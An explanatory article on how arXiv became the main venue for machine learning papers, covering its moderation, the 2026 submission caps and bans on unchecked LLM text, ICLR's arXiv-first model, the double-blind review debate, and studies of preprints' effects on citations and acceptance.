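# How arXiv became the default publication venue for machine learning research

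## What is arXiv, and how does posting there differ from publishing at a conference?

arXiv (pronounced "archive") is a free online server where researchers post papers for anyone to read, mostly in computer science, physics and mathematics. Paul Ginsparg, a physicist then at Los Alamos, wrote its first scripts in the summer of 1991 to automate an email list that carried new string theory papers, as arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, recalls in CERN Courier's *At the bend in the curve* (2026). Cornell University housed the server for 25 years, and on 1 July 2026 arXiv became an independent nonprofit.

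arXiv does not conduct peer review, the process in which other researchers assess a paper and a journal or conference decides, on the basis of their reports, whether to accept it. Two terms turn on that point. An e-print is any version of a paper that its authors put online themselves, before or after acceptance. A preprint is an e-print that they make public before a peer-reviewed venue has accepted the paper. Someone who uploads a paper the week after a conference accepts it has therefore posted an e-print but not a preprint. The arXiv-first habit, which deep-learning researchers took up during the 2010s, consists in posting on arXiv before peer review ends, or without seeking it at all.

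Computer scientists, unlike most other scientists, send much of their best work to conferences instead of journals. Three dominate machine learning: NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). These conferences distribute papers and also certify them, since readers know that specialists chose them over others. arXiv distributes papers without certifying them.

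### Posting the paper on arXiv

Suppose a doctoral student finishes a paper on image recognition in early May. She registers with arXiv, chooses a category (such as cs.LG for machine learning or cs.AI for artificial intelligence) and uploads her files. Under arXiv's *Submission Guidelines*, she also grants it an irrevocable licence to distribute the work. If she has never posted in that subject area, she may also need an established arXiv author to endorse her. For most students, the obvious choice is their supervisor. She sends the endorser a six-character code, which the endorser enters on a form before answering yes or no. arXiv wants endorsers to know the person or see the paper, and to refuse anyone who doesn't know the basic facts of the field. It does not expect them to read the paper closely or verify its results.

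Moderators then check that the submission is scholarly and in the right category. They are volunteers with advanced degrees in the subject. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that papers by established authors with a clean record usually pass and that newcomers get a closer look, but that most of the time the moderator glances at the title and abstract and sees no problem. Moderators put a smaller fraction on hold because the category looks wrong, the topic is outside arXiv's scope, or the text is rubbish or contains something odd. Under its *Policies for specific content types*, arXiv also excludes some kinds of document, including slides, posters, research proposals and undergraduate research, and articles should be "complete final drafts". Moderators may decline a paper that they find unoriginal or insignificant, as a referee might, but they write no report for the author and do not systematically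 check whether the experiments support the conclusions.

arXiv announces new papers at 20:00 US Eastern time from Sunday to Thursday, and each announcement covers what arrived before a 14:00 cut-off. By the timetable in *Availability of submissions*, a paper that no moderator holds waits at least six hours and, outside holidays, at most 78: one that arrives just after the Friday cut-off appears on Monday evening. On announcement the paper receives a permanent identifier that begins with the year and month. arXiv never back-dates it, so a paper that the student uploads in late May and a moderator holds into June carries a June number. The public date also lets her lay early claim to the idea, as the journalist Nicola Jones notes in *ArXiv Grows Up*.

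An author who finds a mistake can post a corrected version. arXiv numbers the versions and keeps the earlier ones public. After the fifth version, it accepts at most one replacement a week. arXiv treats an announced paper as part of the permanent record and considers removing it only if the submitter had no legal right to grant the licence.

### Submitting it to a conference

The student could send the same paper to NeurIPS, whose deadline in recent years has fallen in May. If she misses it by even an hour, she has to wait for another conference. She uploads a copy without her name to OpenReview, a website that ICLR first used in 2013. The public can read whichever submissions, reviews and comments each conference makes visible there.

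A handful of researchers, many of whom have also submitted papers in the same round, then read the paper. Review is double-blind, meaning the conference does not tell authors and reviewers each other's names. Over the summer the reviewers score the paper and write reports, and the authors respond. A more senior researcher, the area chair, weighs the reports and responses and recommends a decision. Decisions come out in September and the conference meets in December. The student waits about four months for a decision, whereas arXiv would have made the paper public within days.

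NeurIPS has lately accepted about a quarter of submissions. ICLR's deadline tends to fall within a week or two of the NeurIPS decisions, and ICML's within days of ICLR's decisions in January, so authors revise rejected papers (sometimes barely) and submit them to the next conference. A sound paper that is unlucky with its reviewers twice can easily spend a year in review. NeurIPS and ICML ordinarily keep rejected papers private, while ICLR leaves them on OpenReview with their reviews.

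The student can post the paper to arXiv and submit it to a conference in the same week, because all three conferences allow preprints while reviewers read the anonymous copy. By the time NeurIPS accepts the paper, certifying that it passed peer review, other groups may have already read the arXiv version and built on it.

### What arXiv checks now, and why it has tightened the rules

For a long time arXiv could get by with few checks because its authors had reputations to protect. Its early users were professional researchers, and Sigurðsson says they posted only when they were ready, since colleagues would notice a bad paper and remember who wrote it. The time it took to write a paper was also a restraint. Language models have removed much of that restraint, and they let people with no reputation to protect produce something that looks like a paper.

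arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, a post on arXiv's blog by Kat Boboris (2026). Monthly submissions doubled in eight years, then nearly doubled again in two. In those last two years, submissions to cs.AI grew more than sixfold, according to the biologist Prachee Avasthi (2026), a critic of arXiv's response. The September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, more than one for every five submissions.

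Some of this growth is legitimate. Boboris grants that AI tools also speed up parts of honest research, and the totals do not separate this work from junk. But arXiv, as quoted in Gault (2026), also reports more "thin papers of narrow scope", more salami papers (several articles sliced from one study) and more dense, AI-written text. Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, said in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) that in computer science and AI, a complete paper on arXiv can confer status by itself, a role that traditionally belonged to journals and conferences. This may add to the pressure by giving people a motive to post more.

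arXiv began with computer science. Under a rule it announced on 31 October 2025, in *Attention Authors* (2025), review articles (surveys of a field's literature) and position papers (which argue for a view) must pass peer review and win acceptance at a journal or conference before their authors submit them to the computer science category. Authors have to include documentation of this, and arXiv warned that it would probably reject papers that lacked it. It was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, it explained in a statement that 404 Media, a technology news site, quoted, and it dismissed many of the new papers as "little more than annotated bibliographies". Strictly, this was enforcement. Neither type had ever been on arXiv's list of accepted content, as The Decoder, an AI news site, reported; moderators had let some in at their discretion. Ordinary research papers escape the requirement.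 For surveys and position papers, though, the conference now comes first and arXiv second, so a new one should reach the server as an e-print that is no longer a preprint.

Until 21 January 2026, an email address from a university or other reputable research institution was enough to qualify a newcomer to submit to arXiv. First-time submitters now need an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field, Library Learning Space (2026) reported. In mathematics, according to *Math Endorsement*, an account may instead qualify automatically if its owner has an institutional address and has claimed ownership of a paper that a co-author submitted. Ralph Wijers, the astronomer who then chaired arXiv's editorial council, attributed the stricter rule to a rise in fraudulent submissions, many of them AI-generated, and hoped to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from sending in rubbish.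 The rule also affects honest outsiders, such as self-taught engineers and students in departments where nobody posts on arXiv, who now have to persuade a stranger to endorse them.

In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, the chair of arXiv's computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence that the authors did not check the results of LLM generation" (an LLM, or large language model, is an AI system that writes text). After the year, their papers must be accepted by a reputable peer-reviewed venue before they can be posted on arXiv. His examples, which 404 Media reproduced, were references to papers that do not exist and remarks that the model had left in the text, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers from the experiments. arXiv allows authors to use language models, but it asks them to report any significant use and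 holds each author responsible for everything in the paper.

The ban seems slightly less strict in practice than in the announcement. According to The Next Web, a section chair must confirm each ban, and authors can appeal. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier (2026) that authors can request reinstatement after the year-long ban. Depending on the offence, arXiv then requires peer-reviewed work from them "in a number of cases", and three such papers typically end the restriction, Sigurðsson said. Co-authors share responsibility unless someone added their names without consent.

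Zhenyue Zhao, Ginsparg and others found nearly 150,000 invented references in papers posted on four preprint servers in 2025 alone. That figure covers more than arXiv, and one careless manuscript can contain dozens of such references. Still, Richardson told Times Higher Education that, by the study's estimate, thousands of manuscripts with invented references will reach arXiv every year. He doubts that the staff can judge so many cases and hear the appeals, and if arXiv punishes only a few, authors have little reason to fear the ban. Anna Abalkina, a research-integrity campaigner at the Free University of Berlin, welcomed the ban. In her view, it is aimed mainly at paper mills, businesses that sell manufactured papers, and legitimate authors can appeal.

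The broadest rule, which took effect on 1 October 2026, limits each submitter in every field to two new submissions per calendar month and three active submissions at a time. The count covers all categories and includes rejected papers but excludes co-authored papers that someone else submits, according to a summary by the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026), who adds that the limit of three dates from 2024. Previously, individual moderators decided when to restrict a prolific author. Dietterich said in a statement quoted by Gault that a relatively small proportion of authors were submitting many low-quality papers and taking up a disproportionate share of moderators' time, so good papers could wait days or weeks.

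arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, the first month under the cap, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is about 4 per cent more than in September. The increase does not prove that the cap has failed, since nobody knows how many submissions there would have been without it, and limiting a small group of heavy submitters could spare moderators a good deal of work even if the total kept rising.

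Avasthi objects to the principle. In *arXiv Is Killing Itself So AI Doesn't Have To*, a post she says she drafted with the AI model Claude, she argues that arXiv is limiting the pace of science to what its volunteers have time to handle, even though AI tools now let honest researchers get from one result to the next in days. She also thinks the cap affects the wrong people, because a paper mill can rotate its submitters, while a laboratory with three papers ready after two years of work, or a student posting thesis chapters, runs into the limit. She expects cautious authors to hold back unusual work because a rejection uses up one of their two slots. She wants arXiv to automate more of its checking and to process papers faster when they link their claims to data and code.

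Part of this criticism can be answered, because moderators' time is limited with or without a cap. Without one, submissions wait in a queue, including those from careful authors. Automation is not a quick solution either. Sigurðsson had told CERN Courier in July that tools exist, but that they take a lot of work to test and deploy and soon go out of date as AI systems change and users adapt. The complaint that the cap is poorly targeted is harder to answer, because Dietterich himself attributes the problem to a small proportion of authors, while the cap applies to everyone. Boboris calls the cap a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out what to ask of authors who use AI. Avasthi replies that arXiv has promised only to monitor the situation and adjust, and has not said what would have to happen before it lifts the cap.

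## How and why did deep-learning researchers start posting before peer review?

Computer scientists came to arXiv late. In 1998 the Association for Computing Machinery worked with arXiv and others to open a computer science section, the Computing Research Repository, but it attracted few papers in its first ten years, according to Sutton and Gong (2017). Authors who put their papers online mostly used their own home pages. These worked for readers who already knew whose work they wanted, but were little help to anyone who wanted to hear about every new paper on a subject, which arXiv's notifications make easy.

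### LeCun's case for posting first

Yann LeCun, a neural-network researcher at New York University, made the best-known argument for changing this in *A New Publishing Model in Computer Science*, a pamphlet that Sutton and Gong date to 2009. He argued that selective conferences delay good ideas because overloaded reviewers favour small improvements to familiar methods and reject ideas that need years to mature. In his account, repeated resubmission can keep an important paper in "reviewing purgatory" for months or years, and somebody else may publish the idea in the meantime.

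LeCun's main example was SIFT, David Lowe's method for picking out distinctive points in an image so a computer can recognise the same object in another picture. Lowe submitted early versions to the computer vision conferences ICCV and CVPR in about 1997 and 1998, and both rejected them. ICCV accepted a revised paper in 1999, but only as a poster. Lowe decided that the field wasn't interested, applied for a patent and planned to promote the method to industry instead. The journal version appeared in 2004, and LeCun reports that it became the most cited paper in engineering in 2005.

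LeCun thought the delay had set back object recognition by several years. The dates support only part of this claim. Posting Lowe's paper in 1997 would have made it public about two years sooner, but it was in print from 1999, and by LeCun's own account researchers accepted the method only after Lowe had demonstrated a working real-time system. In those later years Lowe lacked readers, which posting the paper to a repository would not have guaranteed.

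LeCun proposed to separate dissemination from evaluation. Authors would post a paper on a public repository as soon as they thought it fit to read, and others could cite it at once. What he called reviewing entities would evaluate it afterwards. A reviewing entity could be an editorial board, an informal group or one person. Any of them could review any paper, and several could endorse the same one. They would publish their reviews, which readers could rate and cite. He compared this to a stock exchange, with reviewers competing to spot good papers early. To get people to use the repository, he suggested making it the compulsory submission site for "a couple of major conferences".

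LeCun thought the main danger was "a deluge of terrible papers", but he considered it unlikely because "merely posting papers will not count for anything on your CV". He expected that people would ignore bad papers and that authors would not want their names on them. arXiv did not seem to have the problem at the time, but the submission caps and bans of 2026 show that it does now. LeCun's premise about CVs has also weakened. For *Everyone Else Does It* (2025), Zhou, Chen and colleagues interviewed 15 researchers in AI and human-computer interaction. One doctoral student told them that employers now take an interest in papers still under review, and that for a beginner "even one paper really matters".

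### ICLR makes arXiv compulsory

LeCun soon had a conference on which to try the idea. He and Yoshua Bengio, a deep-learning researcher at the Université de Montréal, founded ICLR, which first met in 2013. The organisers copied whole sentences from the pamphlet into ICLR's *Publication Model*. Together with the instructions in ICLR's *Submission*, it set out the following procedure:

1. Authors posted their paper on arXiv by 15 January 2013 and waited for it to appear, which could take about 30 hours.
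2. They registered the paper on OpenReview, which linked to the arXiv version.
3. The programme committee chose anonymous reviewers and published their reviews without their names. Anyone else could comment under a real name, or ask the chairs for permission to become an anonymous reviewer.
4. Authors replied to the comments and revised the paper as often as they liked.
5. On a fixed date the committee considered the papers, reviews and comments, and chose what to present as talks and posters.

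Researchers could submit the remaining papers elsewhere, while ICLR kept the reviews and arXiv links online, so rejection no longer kept people from reading a paper. The other half of LeCun's plan, a market of competing reviewers, did not happen, and a single committee still decided which papers to accept.

The arXiv rule was still in force for the 2016 conference. ICLR's *Call for Papers (Main Track)* (2015) required authors to supply an arXiv number by 19 November 2015, and the organisers removed any submission without one. Zachary Lipton, a doctoral student with one accepted and one rejected paper that year, described the process in KDnuggets' *The ICLR Experiment*. He valued the nearly 900 public reviews, since a student might otherwise see only a handful in several years, and he noted that several rejected papers had proved influential. The open commenting disappointed him because most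 papers received no public comments, researchers hesitated to criticise colleagues under their own names, and some authors asked him to comment on their work. LeCun had expected rivals and collaborators to review any paper that attracted interest, but few of them volunteered at ICLR.

ICLR dropped its arXiv requirement for its 2017 conference, whose deadline was 4 November 2016. OpenReview would now host the papers, so there was "no requirement to submit to arXiv", according to ICLR's *Conference Track* call for that year. Submissions still carried their authors' names and were public from the start.

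It is hard to say how much of the habit ICLR created. The conference had only 67 submissions in 2013, by Sutton and Gong's count, and 647 in 2017, so its rule directly affected a modest number of papers. But many of the researchers who submitted were the people building deep learning, and for four conferences in a row they had to post their papers first.

### The dispute over double-blind review

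Compulsory posting conflicted with anonymous review, because arXiv shows authors' names and most machine learning conferences hid them from reviewers. Researchers had argued over this at NIPS (the former name of NeurIPS) when LeCun presented his plan there. *Future Publication Models @ NIPS*, a blog post about the debate, records Hanna Wallach's objection that double-blind review matters most to people who are unknown or come from unknown institutions. Others thought anonymity should not prevent authors from posting their work. One participant worried about new students, who need criticism of their early attempts without having those attempts permanently attached to their names.

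A speaker at an ICML 2013 workshop made the fuller case for double-blind review in a talk later published as *The Benefits of Double-Blind Review*. The speaker answered the complaint that reviewers can guess the authors anyway by citing studies in which reviewers who tried to name the authors or institutions were right only 25 to 42 per cent of the time. The speaker also warned of bias, much of it unconscious. Reviewers may give well-known researchers the benefit of the doubt, and in one study American reviewers favoured American papers more strongly than foreign reviewers did. The journal *Behavioral Ecology* published more papers by women after it adopted double-blind review, although other researchers disputed whether the policy was the cause. The speaker added that hiding names makes the process look fair, which matters to people deciding whether to take part.

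The speaker admitted that the research was mixed and that most studies covered a single journal or discipline. None of the findings in the talk came from machine learning conferences. The figures on guessing also apply to reviewers who have only the manuscript, not to those who find the same title on arXiv and can see who wrote it.

LeCun had already addressed the conflict with double-blind review in the pamphlet and in comments on the NIPS debate. He called it "clearly the main issue with this proposal", but he thought anonymity removed only one of several biases. Reviewers could still be biased by awkward English, missing citations to their own work, or an unfashionable word such as "neural". He remembered facing such prejudice as a student at a little-known French laboratory. If reviewers had to publish their reports, readers could catch blatant bias, and a biased rejection would do less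 damage because the paper would already be public. He cited physics and mathematics as evidence that good papers by unknown authors eventually get noticed.

LeCun's argument about rejection is persuasive, but his argument about getting noticed relies on "a few famous examples", and nobody hears of the good papers that readers missed. He partly conceded this elsewhere in the pamphlet, writing that readers might ignore unknown authors, "but at least they will be published". His plan would shift some power from biased reviewers to readers, who also pay attention to famous names.

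One contributor to the NIPS discussion suggested that authors post the named paper on arXiv and then submit an anonymous copy for review. ICLR allowed this for 2018. Its *Conference Track* call for that year introduced double-blind review but added that the organisers would "not forbid authors from posting their paper on arXiv", so anonymity now depended on reviewers not looking for the named version. For anyone who wanted to cite a submission during the review period, OpenReview supplied a reference without the authors' names.

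### How far the habit spread, and which rules allowed it

To measure the change, Sutton and Gong compared the 82,427 papers that 63 selective computer science conferences published between 2007 and 2017 with 177,129 papers in arXiv's computer science and statistics sections. They counted a match when the titles were identical and the author lists shared at least part of a name. All 25 matches they checked by hand were correct, and they estimated that the method found 94 per cent of the true matches, so their figures are slightly low.

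The share of papers on arXiv rose from under 1 per cent in 2007 to 23 per cent in 2017. That includes papers posted only after a conference had accepted them. Sutton and Gong separated these out by comparing arXiv dates with the dates when 17 conferences announced their decisions. ICML published 427 papers in 2017. Authors put 278 of them (65 per cent) on arXiv, and posted 204 (48 per cent of the 427) before ICML had accepted them. Posting before acceptance was therefore common at ICML by 2017, but slightly less than half of papers were posted that early, at least among accepted papers, the only ones the study could cover.

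Conferences had very different rules on preprints, and authors' behaviour differed too:

| Conference in 2017 | Rule on preprints | Accepted papers on arXiv | Posted before the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML (machine learning) | Allowed | 65% | 48% |
| STOC (theoretical computer science) | Encouraged | 64% | 50% |
| ACL (computational linguistics) | Authors had to declare them | 46% | 9% |
| AAAI (artificial intelligence) | Discouraged during review | 25% | 12% |
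| SIGIR (information retrieval) | Discouraged during review | 21% | 0% |

Theorists submitting to STOC posted early about as often as machine learning researchers, even though STOC, unlike ICLR, did not require it. STOC did not use double-blind review, so its authors had no anonymity to lose by posting. At ACL, by contrast, authors posted nearly half the papers to arXiv, but most waited for acceptance. Rules do not fully explain when researchers posted. Many AAAI authors seem not to have known of the organisers' request, and a community that already likes preprints will tend to write permissive rules.

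Machine learning's two largest conferences had allowed preprints for several years by then. NIPS stated in 2017 that "Prior submissions on arXiv.org are permitted." The NeurIPS paper template now has a "preprint" setting that restores authors' names and prints "Preprint. Work in progress." at the foot of the page, according to the 2026 instructions reproduced in *Increasing Missingness to Reduce Bias* (2026). Authors may distribute that version freely as long as they don't say where they have submitted it.

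ACL took longer. It adopted a rule barring authors from posting or advertising a preprint under their own names from one month before the deadline until review ended, and had lifted it by 2025. ACL Rolling Review, the association's shared reviewing service, says authors may now post at any time, though it tries to give priority to reviews from people who don't know who wrote the paper. Because of the change, the group of at least one doctoral student interviewed by Zhou and colleagues no longer waits for acceptance before posting.

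Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, found that about 80 per cent of NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML papers from 2022 to 2024 had an arXiv number in the index Semantic Scholar. ICML's share was 83 per cent in 2022 and 80 per cent in 2024, so the rise since 2017 may have levelled off. Ritzert did not check when authors had posted, and nobody seems to have repeated Sutton and Gong's comparison of dates for these years.

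The share is lower among all papers submitted to ICLR, including the rejected ones. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (Jung, Pyeon and colleagues, 2025) found arXiv versions of 14,012 of the 28,086 submissions it examined from 2017 to 2025, or about half. Some of those were posted after submission. Machine learning is still well ahead of some neighbouring fields. *TopVenues* (2026) puts the figure at about 29 per cent for the four leading computer security conferences of 2024 and 2025, though it searched only arXiv's security category and will have missed papers filed in other categories.

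Rules made early posting possible, but researchers also needed a reason to do it. Thirteen of the 15 people whom Zhou and colleagues interviewed mentioned visibility, eleven complained about the quality or strictness of reviews, and seven complained about how long reviews took. Several also feared that someone would beat them to a result. Nine regarded posting as the norm in computing, and one had picked it up from her adviser without discussing it. Fifteen interviews are too few to show how common each motive is, and two of the participants had never posted a preprint, but the interviews suggest that newcomers now learn the habit as ordinary practice.

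### Faster corrections and more haste

Sutton and Gong wrote that by 2017, nobody could keep up with deep learning without following arXiv closely. Researchers sometimes presented a paper in the same conference session as the work that built on it.

Criticism could appear just as fast. ICLR 2018 received several papers on defences against adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly, often invisibly, to make a computer misidentify them. Submissions closed on 27 October 2017, and ICLR announced its decisions on 29 January and met on 30 April. Dietterich, already an arXiv moderator at the time, recalled in a published discussion (AIhub, 2020) that a group at Berkeley had defeated the defences before the conference took place. Under the older system, most researchers would have first seen the papers at about the time of the meeting, and the refutation would have waited for a later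 conference.

Dietterich credited arXiv with this rapid exchange of claims and rebuttals. OpenReview deserves some of the credit, because ICLR's submissions were public there too. Both sites let critics start work before a committee had decided whether the defences were worth publishing.

Bengio came to worry about the pace of the field. In *Time to rethink the publication process in machine learning*, he wrote that a major deadline came roughly every two months, and that students sometimes asked him, two months before one, for an idea they could finish in time. He guessed that students now completed a doctorate with at least 50 per cent more papers than 20 or 30 years earlier, and he thought many of those papers were minor, careless or wrong. He believed that some of the most important advances had come from people who took time to think and to check their work.

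Bengio mostly blamed conference deadlines and competition for this. He thought arXiv had greatly sped up the circulation of ideas and now circulated them much better than conferences did. He therefore suggested that authors submit their work, whenever it was ready, to a journal with quick reviewing. Conferences would then choose from the papers the journal had accepted, even ones a year or two old. Authors would have no deadline to rush for, and reviewers could ask for repeated improvements.

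This might well produce better journal papers, but it would not stop anyone from posting a hasty version on arXiv in the meantime. LeCun had expected authors' concern for their reputations to deter them, but the interviews by Zhou and colleagues give some reason to doubt this. Ten of the 15 researchers raised concerns about quality control in preprints, and one complained of "a lot of overclaiming, a lot of incomplete work in progress".

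## Does posting first win credit, and what happens when unreviewed work is cited?

A researcher is scooped when a rival publishes the same result first. A preprint gives some protection, because its author can point to its public date if they later have to defend a priority claim (a claim to have had a result first).

Mishkin, Tabb and Matas (2020), who argue for early posting in *ArXiving Before Submission Helps Everyone*, describe a case in which posting first won credit. In June 2016 Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel posted a paper that proposed SiLU, an activation function (a formula that a neural network applies to the output of each unit). ICLR rejected the paper for its 2017 conference, and few people noticed the function. In 2017 a Google Brain group proposed the same function as Swish, and it became popular under that name. The arXiv record showed that SiLU came first, and the software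 libraries TensorFlow and PyTorch now use the original name.

Without a preprint, an author may risk being scooped for a long time. Mishkin and colleagues simulated a paper that has a 20 per cent chance of acceptance at each submission, while a competitor may have the same idea after any rejection. At those odds a paper needs five attempts on average, and about a third of papers are still unpublished after five. The simulation gives every paper the same chance, so it exaggerates the wait for a strong one.

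This danger explains why one group's posting pushes others to post. Suppose two groups are finishing similar papers. If one posts, the other can no longer present the idea as new, and its best defence is to post at once and show that it had the idea independently. If neither has posted, each gains by posting first. Both might prefer to spend another two months on experiments, but neither can safely wait unless the other does too. One doctoral student told Zhou and colleagues about two very similar papers that appeared on arXiv two days apart, and thought that either group would have been scooped if it had waited. Another student called arXiv "kind of like an insurance".

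### The image-captioning papers of late 2014

In the autumn of 2014, several groups reached the same idea almost together, teaching neural networks to write a sentence describing a picture. In October, a group from the Chinese company Baidu and the University of California, Los Angeles posted the first of its two papers, *Explain Images with Multimodal Recurrent Neural Networks* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2014), which connected a network that analyses images to one that produces text word by word. Google's *Show and Tell* (2014), which also used a network of the second kind, followed on 17 November. Groups at Microsoft, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto also posted captioning papers late that year.

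In December, the Baidu and UCLA group posted its second paper, *Deep Captioning with Multimodal Recurrent Neural Networks (m-RNN)* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2014), which tested the group's model on four collections of images instead of three. *On Architectures for Including Visual Information in Neural Language Models* (2019) lists the October paper under NIPS 2014 and the December one under ICLR 2015. The December posting is weak evidence of a race, because ICLR still required authors to post on arXiv.

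The October date made Baidu and UCLA's claim several weeks older than Google's, but it did not decide who got recognition. Google's group reported raising the best score on one set of images from 25 to 59, on a measure that compares computer-written captions with human ones. Humans scored about 69. In a follow-up also called *Show and Tell*, Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues (2016) report that their Google system tied with Microsoft Research's for first place in a 2015 captioning competition. A best score stands only until somebody posts a better one, which gives groups another reason to post quickly.

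Other researchers benefited from the speed. By February 2015, *Show, Attend and Tell*, which Bengio co-wrote, could already describe a "recent surge of research interest" in captioning and present a new method.

### Half-finished papers and the dispute of June 2017

In a 2016 blog post, the deep-learning researcher Kyunghyun Cho wrote that a flood of submissions appeared on arXiv a day or two after a conference deadline, and that quite a few were poor. He suspected that authors posted half-finished papers because they feared being scooped or assumed they could upload a better version later, and he admitted to having done it himself. In his informal poll, about two thirds of respondents said they posted their conference submissions, though most respondents were people close to him in deep learning or language processing.

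Cho complained mainly about the effect on readers. A researcher who sees an interesting title can hardly ignore it, spends 10 to 30 minutes on the paper, and then realises it would have been better to wait a few months for the next version. Hundreds of people may each lose half an hour this way to a draft that took its author little effort to post. Readers may also draw a wrong conclusion from thin experiments.

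Yoav Goldberg, a language-processing researcher at Bar-Ilan University, made a sharper accusation in June 2017 about *Adversarial Generation of Natural Language*, a preprint from the Montreal laboratory MILA. The researchers had trained one network to generate text and a second to tell that text from real examples, so that the first would learn to fool the second. According to Synced's *Deep Learning Paper Sparks Online Feud!*, Goldberg thought the title promised far more than the paper delivered. The researchers had tested their method partly on sentences from simple artificial grammars, and some of the sentences they showed were ungrammatical. He accused them of over-selling and of flag-planting, which means posting unfinished or overstated work to be counted as first.

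Goldberg thought the paper mattered, even as a preprint, because many people take papers from a reputable laboratory seriously. He predicted that everyone working on the subject would have to cite it, so its authors would "accumulate citations. And reputation". LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, replied the next day that posting on arXiv was "simply much more efficient than the traditional model of publication". Goldberg answered by comparing arXiv to the patent system, which he considered reasonable, and sloppy papers with broad titles to patent trolling, which he considered an abuse of that system.

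### Testing the two claims

Some researchers feel the obligation Goldberg described. An assistant professor interviewed by Zhou and colleagues resented requests to cite preprints that she thought reviewers would have rejected nine times out of ten. But an associate professor in the same study sometimes chose not to cite a paper because it was only on arXiv.

Citation counts suggest that most unreviewed papers gain little standing. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *How many preprints have actually been printed and why*, traced 141,961 computer science papers first posted on arXiv between 2008 and 2017. Papers that reached a reviewed publication had a median of 10 citations, compared with one for those that did not. More than a third of the unpublished papers had none. Reviewers may have picked the better papers, or publication may have brought readers, and the figures cannot show which. They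 also do not separate out famous laboratories, which were Goldberg's concern.

A few unreviewed papers become very influential, sometimes deservedly. SqueezeNet, a compact image-recognition network, already had over 100 citations when ICLR rejected it because a reviewer found its novelty "very limited". Mishkin and colleagues report that it had almost 3,000 by 2020 without ever appearing in a conference or journal. Many of the people citing it were using the network, which is a better reason to cite a paper than obligation.

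Most papers on arXiv eventually go through peer review. Lin and colleagues matched 66 per cent of their sample to a reviewed publication with the same title and another 11 per cent to one with a changed title, or 77 per cent in all. The second group is less certain because a language model made those matches, and it was right 78 per cent of the time in testing. The 77 per cent is not the success rate of preprints at leading conferences, because Lin and colleagues also counted e-prints that authors uploaded after publication and accepted any reviewed outlet, including book chapters. Later acceptance also does not undo what readers took from an early version.

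LeCun's claim about efficiency holds up well for speed. Goldberg published his criticism while the paper was still new, and thousands of comments followed on social media, whereas conference reviews would have taken months. But people who find a paper on arXiv may never see the blog post that criticises it, and LeCun's comparison leaves out the time Cho's readers wasted.

How well traditional peer review works also matters. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt give the example of batch normalization, a widely used technique that rescales the values passing between a network's layers during training. Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced it in a peer-reviewed paper in 2015. They attributed its success to reducing "internal covariate shift", roughly the way the distribution of those values keeps changing as the network learns. Lipton and Steinhardt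 object that Ioffe and Szegedy never specify how to measure this change, and they cite later work suggesting that the explanation may be wrong. Another 2015 paper stated that it was "well known" that internal covariate shift makes deep networks hard to train.

The technique worked, so people had good reason to cite the paper. However, its reviewers did not stop a speculative explanation from becoming accepted as fact. Goldberg was right that a weak preprint from a famous laboratory can mislead people, but reviewing it first would not reliably have prevented that.

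### Do papers posted early collect more citations?

In *Citation Count Analysis for Papers with Preprints* (2018), Feldman, Lo and Ammar tried to measure what authors gain by posting early. They imagined two researchers who independently develop the same excellent method. One posts the paper immediately, and the other waits for acceptance. The same conference eventually publishes both papers, but the first researcher may get most of the credit.

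Their data covered 4,392 papers from 16 leading computer science conferences between 2007 and 2016 that were also on arXiv. They compared papers posted before acceptance with papers posted after it, counting citations in the calendar year after the conference. Since they lacked exact acceptance dates for some conferences, they used 28 days after the submission deadline as the cutoff. They controlled for the conference, how long the paper had been on arXiv, and the standing of its most-cited author. Papers posted early had 65 per cent more citations.

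Feldman and colleagues say this does not show that early posting causes citations. They did not measure the quality of the papers or the authors' institutions, and researchers may be quicker to post work they are proud of. The sample also contained only papers that conferences accepted, so it cannot show whether early posting helps a weak preprint that would fail review, which is what Goldberg and LeCun disagreed about.

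### Do preprints influence reviewers?

A named preprint could also help or harm its authors in double-blind review. *To ArXiv or not to ArXiv* (Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2022) anonymously surveyed reviewers at ICML 2021 to find out how often anonymity was at risk. Of the 753 who answered, 36 per cent said they had deliberately searched online for a paper they were reviewing. Only 16 per cent of reviewers took part, and those who had searched may have been less willing to answer, which would make the true share higher.

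Rastogi and colleagues also asked reviewers whether they had seen particular preprints outside the review process. Reviewers had seen 11 per cent of those with an author from a top-ranked institution and 7 per cent of the others. The difference is statistically significant but small, and may arise because better-ranked institutions work on more fashionable topics. Reviewers had not seen over nine in ten of the preprints they were asked about, so searching for papers looks like the bigger threat to anonymity. They had seen about the same share of papers posted in the month before the deadline (8.1 per cent) as of older ones (8.6 per cent). The survey did not measure whether knowing who the authors were changed reviewers' scores.

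Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Causal Effect of Early ArXiving on Paper Acceptance*, paired each of 1,486 ICLR submissions from 2018 to 2022 that were posted before the review deadline with one that was not. The papers in each pair were similar in 18 respects, including topic, length, and the authors' citations and institutions. Papers posted early were about 10 percentage points more likely to be accepted.

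Better papers might explain that gap, so Elazar and colleagues used later citations to estimate how much of it came from quality. They counted each paper's citations over a fixed period from its first public appearance. In simplified form, their estimate is

effect of posting = (A₁ − A₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

where A is the share of papers accepted, C is the share that became highly cited, and the subscripts 1 and 0 stand for papers posted early and their partners. If early papers led by 10 points in acceptance and by 8 points in the share highly cited, the method would attribute 2 points to posting. Elazar and colleagues ran the analysis with nine definitions of "highly cited". The effect fell below 4 points in seven of them, and in four it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. They found no significant difference between authors from more and less prestigious institutions.

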